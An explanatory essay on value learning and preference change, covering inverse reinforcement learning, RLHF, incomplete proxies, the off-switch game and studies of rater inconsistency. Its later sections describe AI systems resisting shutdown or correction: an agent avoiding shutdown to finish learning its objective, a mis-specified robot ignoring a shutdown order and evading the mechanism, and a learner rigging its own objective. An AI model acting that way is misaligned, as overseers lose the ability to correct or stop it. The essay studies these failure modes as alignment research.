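# Value learning as an adaptive process: should an AI system revise its estimate of human preferences when circumstances change?

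## What a value learner infers, and what can change

Value learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. The system starts with many candidate objectives rather than a finished one, and evidence about people makes some candidates more probable and others less. Each candidate is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a numerical score for how good it is. The idea dates from 2011, when Daniel Dewey suggested replacing an agent's single utility function (here, another name for a reward function) with a pool of them, according to LessWrong's entry on value learning. Each function in the pool has a probability that depends on the agent's history of interactions, and the agent takes the action that scores best on average across the pool.

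Researchers try to have machines learn values because objectives written by hand tend to leave things out. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable machine with the task of curing cancer without harming the patient. Nothing in that objective rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, so the machine will accept any amount of either for a slightly better score, even if it has misunderstood nobody. If one harmful method is forbidden, the search moves to the nearest one that nobody thought to forbid. Simpler tasks are also hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video, where nobody can write down the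 rule but a program can learn it from labelled examples. Perhaps a program can learn goals in a similar way.

### Learning from demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

A value learner can use demonstrations of human behaviour as evidence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes someone's behaviour and works out the reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Copying the behaviour would be simpler, but a copy can at best match the person. According to *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on the most far-reaching version of the idea, the main attraction of learning the utility function itself is that a system that has it can pursue what the person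 cares about more capably than the person does.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, which is a strong assumption to make about people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of an unskilled chess player. A learner that assumes the player's moves are good will conclude that the player is trying to lose.

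The usual remedy is a model called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of choosing an action *a* is proportional to exp(βR(*a*)), where R is the person's reward function and β measures how reliably the person chooses actions with higher reward. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1.

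For example, a traveller is choosing among three flights. The cheap flight scores 4 for price and 0 for speed, the middle one scores 2 for each, and the fast one scores 0 for price and 4 for speed. The traveller's preference weights, numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts, are 0.75 for price and 0.25 for speed. The rewards are therefore 3, 2 and 1. With β = 1, the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total of 30.2 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With β = 3, the probability is 95% for the cheap flight and about 0.25% for the fast one.

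A single scale for price and speed is a simplification, but probably a fair one here. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects reward functions as a general account of human values, but accepts them for narrow decisions such as travel planning, where people usually know how to trade one consideration against another.

The learner uses the model in reverse, inferring preferences from choices. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at the start. The traveller is either price-minded, with the weights above, or time-minded, with the weights swapped. A price-minded traveller makes the cheap booking 67% of the time and a time-minded one 9% of the time (still with β = 1). After seeing one cheap booking, the learner applies Bayes' rule, so the odds move to 7.4 to 1 and the probability of "price-minded" rises from 50% to 88%. A second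 cheap booking raises it to 98%. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that this method covers a surprising range of human behaviour if each signal is treated as a choice from a set of options. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot should infer that stopping scored higher than whatever it was about to do.

Pairwise comparisons suit cases where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it. Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and pick the better one. The system fitted a reward function to their answers while training an agent to score well on the current version of that function. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which no contractor could have demonstrated by controlling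 each joint.

Their formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability of preferring *a* to *b* as the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(*a*) − R(*b*))))

If the price-minded traveller compares only the cheap flight with the middling one, the rewards differ by 1, and Boltzmann choice with β = 1 gives a 73% probability of preferring the cheap flight. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change this probability, because it depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare the method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who wins. Developers have since used variants of the method to train large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

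Instructions carry information of both kinds. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studies flight booking and opens with the example "I'd like the JetBlue flight." If that flight is expensive, a learner that looked only at the booking could conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. But the customer named the airline and didn't mention price, which suggests that the airline mattered and leaves their preference about price open. The paper's model treats a speaker as partly trying to get the right flight now and partly describing what they like in general.

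The test was a game for pairs of online workers. One player had hidden weights over eight flight features and described the flight they wanted. The other had to book that flight, then guess the right choice from new sets of three flights. The model that used the wording as well as the booking was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of actions.

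### The assumption of one unchanging reward function

The rules of the flight game kept the hidden weights the same in every round. The learning method also treats them as fixed, so each new remark updates the estimate of a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues find that assuming one unchanging reward function describes a person throughout is the norm in alignment work. They call this the static-preference assumption.

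Assuming that the traveller's preferences are fixed makes the learner slow to respond if they change. In the calculation above, the odds that the traveller is price-minded are about 485 million to one after ten cheap bookings. If the traveller now books the fast flight, the learner divides those odds by 7.4, which leaves about 66 million to one. It will recommend the cheap flight next time with almost as much confidence as before, and it would take nine more fast bookings to bring the odds back to even. The arithmetic is right if the traveller has one set of weights for life. If the weights changed last week, the ten old bookings are evidence about preferences the traveller no longer quite has.

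Few people defend the assumption as literally true, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is reasonable when a system deals with someone only briefly. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that a utility function treats preferences as a black box, with no account of how they develop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. Even without the assumption, a learner still has to decide how to interpret the eleventh booking.

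### Five explanations for one fast flight

Suppose the traveller has a funeral to attend on Thursday and the cheap flight lands on Friday. The traveller has always cared first about arriving in time and then about saving money, but the earlier trips had no deadline. The funeral is a shift, an event that changes the environment the agent acts in, and a different flight now serves the same goal. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of how economists treat the subject, Jacobs (2016) gives a simpler example. It is unsurprising when someone's spending moves from winter boots in January to ice cream in July, even though prices and income have stayed the same.

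It is not always clear whether people's values have changed or only their circumstances. Sotala recalls that American law once gave landowners everything above their land, until aeroplanes made the rule absurd. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. This could be described as a new view of property or as an old view applied to a new technology. In Sotala's reading, the redefinition took little from owners and made a new kind of travel possible. A learner that had recorded only the rule, and not people's reasons for it, could not have worked that out.

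The traveller may instead have learned something. Perhaps passengers on the cheap route miss a connection one time in three, or the employer has begun to refund fares. The traveller still wants the same things but knows more about how to get them. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a change of reward function. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* makes finer distinctions. In its first model, only a person's information changes. In the second, their prior beliefs change as well, and in the third, their fundamental desires can also change.

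People sometimes learn facts about their own preferences. For example, an airline bumps a traveller onto a direct flight, and the traveller discovers how much they had disliked layovers. People do seem to need this sort of experience. *Preference Discovery* cites work in which people predicted their own enjoyment fairly well when the experience was familiar and immediate, but it also cites extensive evidence of systematic errors in forecasting happiness. A value learner can handle this case in principle because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, there is still an underlying preference to learn, which the person does not yet fully know. In practice, discovering a preference can be hard to distinguish from changing one. Jacobs notes that people who absorb experience without noticing may be unable to say whether their information changed or their taste did.

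A traveller with no deadline, news or discovery to prompt a change may still come to care less about thrift than a year ago and more about an afternoon at home. This is preference drift, a sudden or gradual change over time in what a person or population prefers. Standard rational choice theory can't account for it, because the theory attributes every change of preference among options to new information. *A model of non-informational preference change* instead describes each option along many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. The traveller could always see the flight's duration, but only now does it affect the choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that such a change is awkward for an assistant because the new preference is no better informed than the old one, so nobody can treat it as a correction.

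The traveller may also have pressed the wrong button. With β = 3, a price-minded traveller should take the fast flight about once in 420 bookings, so a slip looks like a poor explanation. But that figure depends heavily on the model of error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes even when one option is far better. The same assumption here raises the rate to about once in 28.

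An ordinary reward learner makes none of these distinctions. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would output for that person now. Under that definition, hunger, haste, mistaken beliefs and changed tastes can all appear as a different reward function, unless the method can separate them.

### A fixed reward function that predicts the same bookings

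Some economists would deny that the traveller's preferences ever have to change. George Stigler and Gary Becker wrote in a 1977 paper that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people" (quoted in Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*). The worry behind this view is that a theorist who may say "their preferences changed" whenever a prediction fails can explain anything. Jacobs answers that a theorist who assumes stable preferences can do the same, because a sufficiently complicated fixed utility function also fits any sequence of choices. Whether preferences are stable is then, strictly speaking, a matter of definition.

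The traveller's bookings show why. One model has a single reward function that never changes, and its state (the description of the situation it takes as input) includes urgency. The function weights price at 0.75 and speed at 0.25 when a trip is not urgent, and swaps these weights when it is. The other model leaves urgency out and has a reward function that changes over time, using the first set of weights for trips one to ten and the swapped set from trip eleven onwards. If trip eleven was the first urgent one, both models give the three flights rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for each of the first ten trips, and 1, 2 and 3 for the eleventh. With β = 3, both give each of the eleven bookings a probability of 95%, so the record provides no evidence for one model over the other.

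For the twelfth trip, a holiday with no deadline, the fixed function ranks the cheap flight higher and the changed function ranks the fast flight higher. An assistant authorised to book all of next year's travel today would spend the money quite differently depending on which model it contained.

The twelfth booking could settle the question only if someone can tell whether a trip is urgent without looking at which flight the traveller took. If the modeller is allowed to infer urgency from the booking, a fast flight for the holiday just counts as another urgent trip. Jacobs describes the same move in economics, where a theorist who finds no change in circumstances can still assume an unobservable one.

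Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the equivalence. For any problem in which a person's reward function changes, and any rule for scoring a whole course of events, there is an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function and the same optimal behaviour. To construct it, they include the entire history in the state and give no reward until the last step, when the reward equals the score. A problem with changing rewards can therefore always be restated with a fixed one, but only after someone has chosen the scoring rule. Choosing it means deciding whether to judge the twelfth trip by the traveller's old weights or the new ones, which the theorem does not settle.

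For an assistant, then, the useful distinction is between revising its objective and changing its plan. With the story behind the booking in hand, the sensible response looks fairly obvious in each case:

| What happened before trip eleven | Flight for the holiday | What the assistant should alter |
|---|---|---|
| A funeral set a deadline | Cheap | The plan for trip eleven only |
| The traveller learned that cheap connections fail | Fast, while they go on failing | Its beliefs about flights, and so its plans |
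| The traveller found out how much they dislike layovers | Fast | Its estimate of an objective that has not moved |
| The traveller came to care more about time | Fast | The objective, if the new preference is the one to serve |
| The traveller pressed the wrong button | Cheap | Nothing |

The assistant usually has only the booking as evidence, and that may not be enough to tell the five apart. It still has to decide which of them should make it revise its objective and which should change only its plan.

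## Why an objective fixed at the start can fail

An assistant could avoid having to interpret the eleventh booking by never revising its objective. Its designers would write down what the traveller wants as well as they could at the start. The main theoretical argument against this plan assumes only that the designers will leave something out, so it holds even if the traveller's preferences never change.

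### Optimising an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a principal (a human with goals) and an agent (a robot that does all the work). The human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually raise one attribute only by lowering another. The human can't list everything that matters, so the robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. This objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that matches the human's real goal in some situations but not others. The robot maximizes the proxy, and the model includes almost no assumptions about how.

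Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Overall utility rises at first, because the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being to trade away, but then levels off and falls. This happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

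In a smaller example, two attributes, x and y, must sum to 10. True utility is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of either attribute is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only x.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A robot that starts at (2, 8) increases utility with its first three units of work. The proxy keeps rising after that, so the robot's objective doesn't indicate when further work stops helping. As y approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

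Incompleteness alone does not guarantee harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there, because the robot could otherwise trade what remained for more of an attribute in the proxy. That state may be tolerable. If y could never fall below 1, the robot would stop at (9, 1), and a human who started at (0.5, 9.5), with a utility of 1.56, would be better off.

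Their main theorem gives two conditions for serious loss. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Second, an unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. For any level of utility, some floor is low enough that the robot is bound to end up at or below that level. This guarantee covers every incomplete proxy if and only if the compactness condition holds. The logarithmic example satisfies the theorem's conditions if the attributes are ln x and ln y.

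So the "arbitrarily low" claim depends partly on how bad the neglected things can get, because that limits how much damage an incomplete objective can do.

### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human check the robot at regular intervals and either switch it off or give it a new proxy. To choose the proxy, the human needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute divided by the amount of the shared resource that increase uses. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. At (2, 8) they are 0.5 and 0.125, so the proxy should count x. At (5, 5) both are 0.2, and the human should stop the robot. If the human is late and finds the robot at (7, 3), utility has fallen from 3.22 to 3.04, and a new proxy that counts only y will bring it back to 3.22.

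The result holds only under demanding conditions. The robot has to move slowly relative to how often the human checks on it. One that moves seven units between checks goes from (2, 8) to (9, 1), and utility falls from 2.77 to 2.20 before the human's next check. The robot also has to be efficient, meaning that it gives up an unmentioned attribute only to gain as much as possible of a mentioned one. A wasteful robot could go from (2, 8) to (2.01, 0.1), which improves the proxy but lowers utility to −1.60. If the human can't rule out that kind of robot, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. The human also has to know which attributes matter most at the moment, which is hard for someone who couldn't list them all at the start.

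Even then, the theorem guarantees improvement but not the best possible outcome. To guarantee the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged and that the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive attributes.

The human in this model has the same utility function throughout, but the state of the world changes, and with it the attribute that most needs attention. The argument therefore supports revising a machine's objective even for someone whose preferences are perfectly stable, and preference drift would be a further reason. But a robot that had ln x + ln y as its objective from the start would not need to revise it, so the argument is against objectives that are both fixed and incomplete.

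### What theory from 2026 adds

An objective can be wrong even if it leaves out no attributes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report a criticism by Neth, who thinks the model should also cover proxies that respond to every attribute in a simplified way. They find that such proxies can be catastrophic too. They prove that in their simplest setting, which has a finite number of possible states, an error about a single state can be enough to cause catastrophe if the human regards no state as perfect.

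One example is a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings. The human values three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1.0 will cause the collision if it optimises well enough. The example shows that this can happen, but it gives no reason to think that training tends to produce that particular mistake.

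A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, whatever actions led to them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective of this kind is safe for a very capable agent to pursue only if it contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The objective has to identify fallbacks as well as one safe outcome, because that outcome may turn out to be unattainable. The amount required is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome multiplied by the number of fallbacks. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of fallbacks.

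The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is too pessimistic about human preferences. A second theorem groups similar outcomes together, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of fallbacks could stay just as large. This argument is less secure than the proofs because it relies on a rather extreme picture of how preferences generalise.

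This work strengthens the case against fixed objectives, but it gives much less support to the claim that updating them solves the problem. The proofs cover only objectives that a designer sets once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to do better, since the designer can react to what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open whether updating would prevent a catastrophe. They also prove that limiting how hard the agent optimises its proxy can work without any updating. With such a limit, some proxy is better than having no useful agent, even when there is very little information about the designer's preferences. In the two-attribute example, likewise, a robot that can move only three units from (2, 8) stops at the best point without any change to its first proxy.

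In another paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure harm on a scale between two reference values. The upper one is the value of the world if there had been no agent, and the lower one is the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world below the upper value but far above the lower one. Falling from (5, 5) to (9, 1) is certainly harmful, but a theorem about low utility can't by itself establish whether the loss is as small as a vase or as large as a civilisation.

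### A reason to ask first

Changing the proxy helps only if the agent permits the change. An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason not to, since replacing the objective will make the agent score worse on the original one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the objective can remove this reason.

In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human, but only the human knows whether the action would do so.

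Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and being switched off is worth 0. If the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. At 95% confidence the figures are 9 for acting and 9.5 for asking. At 99.9% they are 9.98 and 9.99.

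Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general result: if the human is rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain.

People also make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and the robot has confidence *p* (above one half) in its action, asking is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Asking is then better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot should ask when it is 60% confident but not when it is 95% confident. The paper's example is a self-driving car that should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

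A learner that assumes preferences never change can become too confident to ask about them. After ten cheap bookings, the learner described earlier put the odds that the traveller was price-minded at about 485 million to one. With ten points at stake either way, asking before the next cheap booking gains it only about 0.00000002 points. Any penalty for asking outweighs that gain, so the learner stops asking and holds the traveller to preferences it recorded earlier, a failure called lock-in. If the learner instead allows a 5% chance each month that the traveller's priorities have reversed, its confidence after a month without new evidence is at most 95%, however much it has seen before. Asking is then worth at least half a point, and after two months it is worth nearly a whole point.

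Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a single decision about a fixed preference, so the argument here extends their result. It works only if the traveller knows about the change and the learner doesn't. The learner must also assume roughly the right rate of change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with too little confidence is ineffective, as a travel assistant would be if it expected its client's tastes to reverse every morning.

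How the agent treats the prospect of learning also matters. In an example on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI alignment, a robot is 60% sure a customer wants a parcel delivered to their home and 40% sure they want it at the office. If the robot simply maximises its current best guess, it will take a detour to avoid meeting the customer, because a correction would send it to the office, and an office delivery is worth nothing by its current guess. One remedy is to give the robot an unchanging goal, roughly "whatever the customer turns out to want, given all the evidence I will ever have", so that only its beliefs change. The robot then has a reason to ask the customer.

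The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The worst mistake is to run modern code on the old system, which crashes the computer. The pair can average at most 1 point if the assistant always asks, but they average 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best policy sometimes bypasses the user even though both want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational, and an assistant that already knows everything the user knows doesn't need to ask.

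### The problem of fully updated deference

The strongest objection to relying on uncertainty starts from that last case. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI system with three candidate utility functions. The system begins to act on the first, sees its programmers reaching for the shutdown button, and concludes that the right function must be the second or the third. If a compromise between these two would score 3 out of 10, while the humans, left to themselves, would score 6 on whichever is correct, then shutting down looks best.

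But the system can instead avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then optimise that one for a score of 10. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, because a system with nothing left to learn will average over the remaining candidate functions and behave as though the average were a fixed objective.

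If one of the three functions is what the humans want, a score of 10 is good for them too. The danger comes when all three are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Stuart Russell and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The system is uncertain about the colour, but once it learns the answer, it has no further reason to consult anyone.

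Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replies that such a system must have started with a prior that gave every other human goal a probability of zero, and that nobody should build such a system. He adds that "keep observing" is itself an action. If observing is certain to be harmless, there is no problem, and if it might not be, the system has the usual reason to ask permission. He also thinks a small error would be tolerable, because a system whose final objective gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still do far better for them than they could do unaided.

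Yudkowsky answers that a system stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule people now know how to state, the system's average objective at that point will be far from human values. Even a perfect rule would not produce a system that let people switch it off, though they would never need to. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct.

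Russell's 99.9% depends on measuring error by the outcome, which makes the loss small by definition. But a learner can be nearly right about the objective function and still produce an entirely wrong result. The railway agent of Cross and colleagues had an objective that was right about three settings out of four, and it still chose the collision.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of this. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot can take a safe option worth 1, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 depending on something only the human knows. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Because both values are greater than 1, nothing the human says about the unknown fact can change the robot's choice, and it ignores an instruction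 to shut down for the same reason. The 5% of cases that end in a loss of 50 make the game's average payoff negative. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the human can secure an average of 0.9, at least until the robot finds a way around the shutdown mechanism.

For this reason, some later proposals no longer rely on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate value that ranks above the agent's task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result assumes an agent that already tries to optimise the human's utility, and that building such an agent is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to that goal.

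If human preferences keep changing, a system is never fully updated for long, and people may know about a change before it does. This answers part of the objection, because the system has a lasting reason to ask questions. It has a much weaker reason to accept being switched off, since it could refuse and go on learning. If it misreads evidence about preferences, it will also misread each new preference. It might even steer its own learning towards an objective that is easier to satisfy, which is known as rigging.

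### Questions that existing values may not answer

In the off-switch game the human already knows whether the action is good, but Stuart Armstrong's *New circumstances, new values?* describes a situation in which people's existing judgements conflict. Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and most object to brainwashing people into obedience. These judgements have not conflicted before because no human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes of talk, but an AI system might be able to. A value learner that had recorded only people's approval of short conversations would then seem to have their permission to brainwash them. Armstrong expects it to be hard to work out how far that approval depended on what people thought a conversation could do.

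One commenter replies that only the expected effects have changed, not people's values. People have a strong and consistent preference for keeping their agency, and they approved of conversations that did not threaten it. On this reading, the case resembles that of the traveller who learns that cheap connections fail, and the learner should not change its estimate of people's values.

The reply seems right for outright brainwashing, because nearly everyone already has a firm view of it, but it is less convincing for milder cases. For example, conversations with an AI system might reliably move people a tenth of the way towards its opinion, and most of them might be glad of it afterwards. A general wish to keep one's agency does not settle how much influence is too much, and there may be no settled view for a learner to discover. A learner that assumes people can rank every pair of options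 will infer a ranking even where none exists. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues more generally that AI systems should model human preferences as incomplete, which allows for pairs of options that a person cannot rank.

Another participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post holds that finding someone's true preferences "cannot be reduced to a learning process", because working them out partly adds things that were not there before. If so, people whom a system asks about a new situation will sometimes form a preference rather than report one, and the way the system asks could affect what they decide.

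## Telling a changed preference from noise and from learning

An assistant that keeps asking still has to interpret the answers. When an answer conflicts with its estimate, the person may have made a mistake, may have changed their preference, or may still be finding out what they like. If the assistant treats mistakes as real changes, its objective will keep changing in response to errors, but if it dismisses real changes, it will lock in an outdated estimate.

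Bayes' rule can weigh these explanations, but someone has to supply the numbers. Suppose that before the eleventh booking, the assistant gives a 5% probability that the weights of the traveller with ten cheap bookings have reversed. With β = 3 and no other source of error, one fast booking raises that probability to over 95%. If the traveller also picks at random 10% of the time, the same booking raises it only to 57%, or to 20% if the assistant starts from 1% instead of 5%. A second fast booking would raise the 57% to 97%, but after a single booking the result depends almost entirely on the assumed rates of slips and changes.

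### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question is one way to estimate these rates. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

Ignoring ties, two explanations fit the 68% agreement between sessions. People's preferences may have stayed the same while they gave the wrong answer 20% of the time in each session. Their two answers would then match whenever both were right or both were wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Alternatively, people may have made no errors, and 32% of their preferences reversed in three days. That seems unlikely for preferences about chatbot replies, but the 68% is not evidence against it. A third session would help distinguish the two explanations, because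 changes in preference accumulate over time and random errors don't. If people only make errors, the first and third sessions should again agree 68% of the time. If another 32% of preferences reverse before the third session, that agreement should fall to 56%.

Noise also comes in several kinds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines 44 cases where someone rated an identical exchange with a chatbot more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The paper classes 25 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no preference to report. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have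 found it balanced once and evasive the other time. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

The scheme has no category for a change of mind, so no case was counted as one. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference, so a rater who had really changed their mind could look like one who never had a view. Any filter that keeps only consistent raters has this problem. It can also keep raters it should remove, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check.

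Keeping inconsistent answers can also distort the results. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Errors like these don't cancel out, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A narrower remedy is to look for carelessness. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates how attentive each user was when comparing replies, though attentive people can also be undecided.

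### Kidney choices over several sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed people for longer. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, life years gained from a transplant and past violent crimes. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

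Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that participants would not recognise them. According to the extended version of the paper, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and the five sessions spanned about 201 hours for participants who completed them all.

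The first measure, response stability, is the share of times that a participant gave their usual answer to a repeated scenario. Someone who chose the same patient in eight showings out of ten scores 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. The 20% figure is closer to guessing than it looks, because stability can't fall below 0.5 and a participant who tossed a coin in each of six showings would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average.

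Answers were less stable when a participant's own weights gave the two patients similar scores, when the participant drew on more features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. At least the first of these findings does not seem enough to support that conclusion, because Boltzmann choice also predicts that reversals are most common when two options are close in value, even for someone whose preferences never change.

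The second measure, model stability, addresses the question more directly. For each participant and session, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 60 answers to estimate how much each feature counted. They then measured how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance. Two models fitted to so few answers will disagree somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, but this disagreement should not depend on the time between sessions. Agreement fell as the gap grew, as it would if changes were accumulating. The correlation was only −0.12, though, so time explains very little of the disagreement.

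Splitting the participants at the median of each measure gives four groups:

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Inferred decision rule | Participants | How the rule developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple at first, then simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More complex at first, then simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with shifting weights |

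A median split puts about half the participants in the "unstable" category on each measure, however stable people are in general, so the group sizes do not show how common instability is.

The simplification in the first two groups has two plausible explanations, and the choices look the same under both. By the fourth session, people may have grown tired of weighing eight features and started looking mainly at one, in which case a system should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them after a couple of hundred cases, and then the later answers are the better guide.

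The unstable groups are ambiguous too. Their preferences may not have formed yet, which would be a reason to keep asking. Or they may think a decision about a kidney deserves a fresh look each time, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest using their current preferences and pointing out the inconsistencies. Careful deliberation is a less likely explanation for the fourth group, because its participants answered faster than those in the third.

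Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry neural network for each participant, and its error rate on unseen answers was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. When they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on all participants' answers, the difference was 5 points, but this model was less accurate than the individual ones for every group. Better methods could not remove all of the gap. If someone departs from their usual answer to a scenario 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the same answer to that scenario will be wrong at least 20% of the time.

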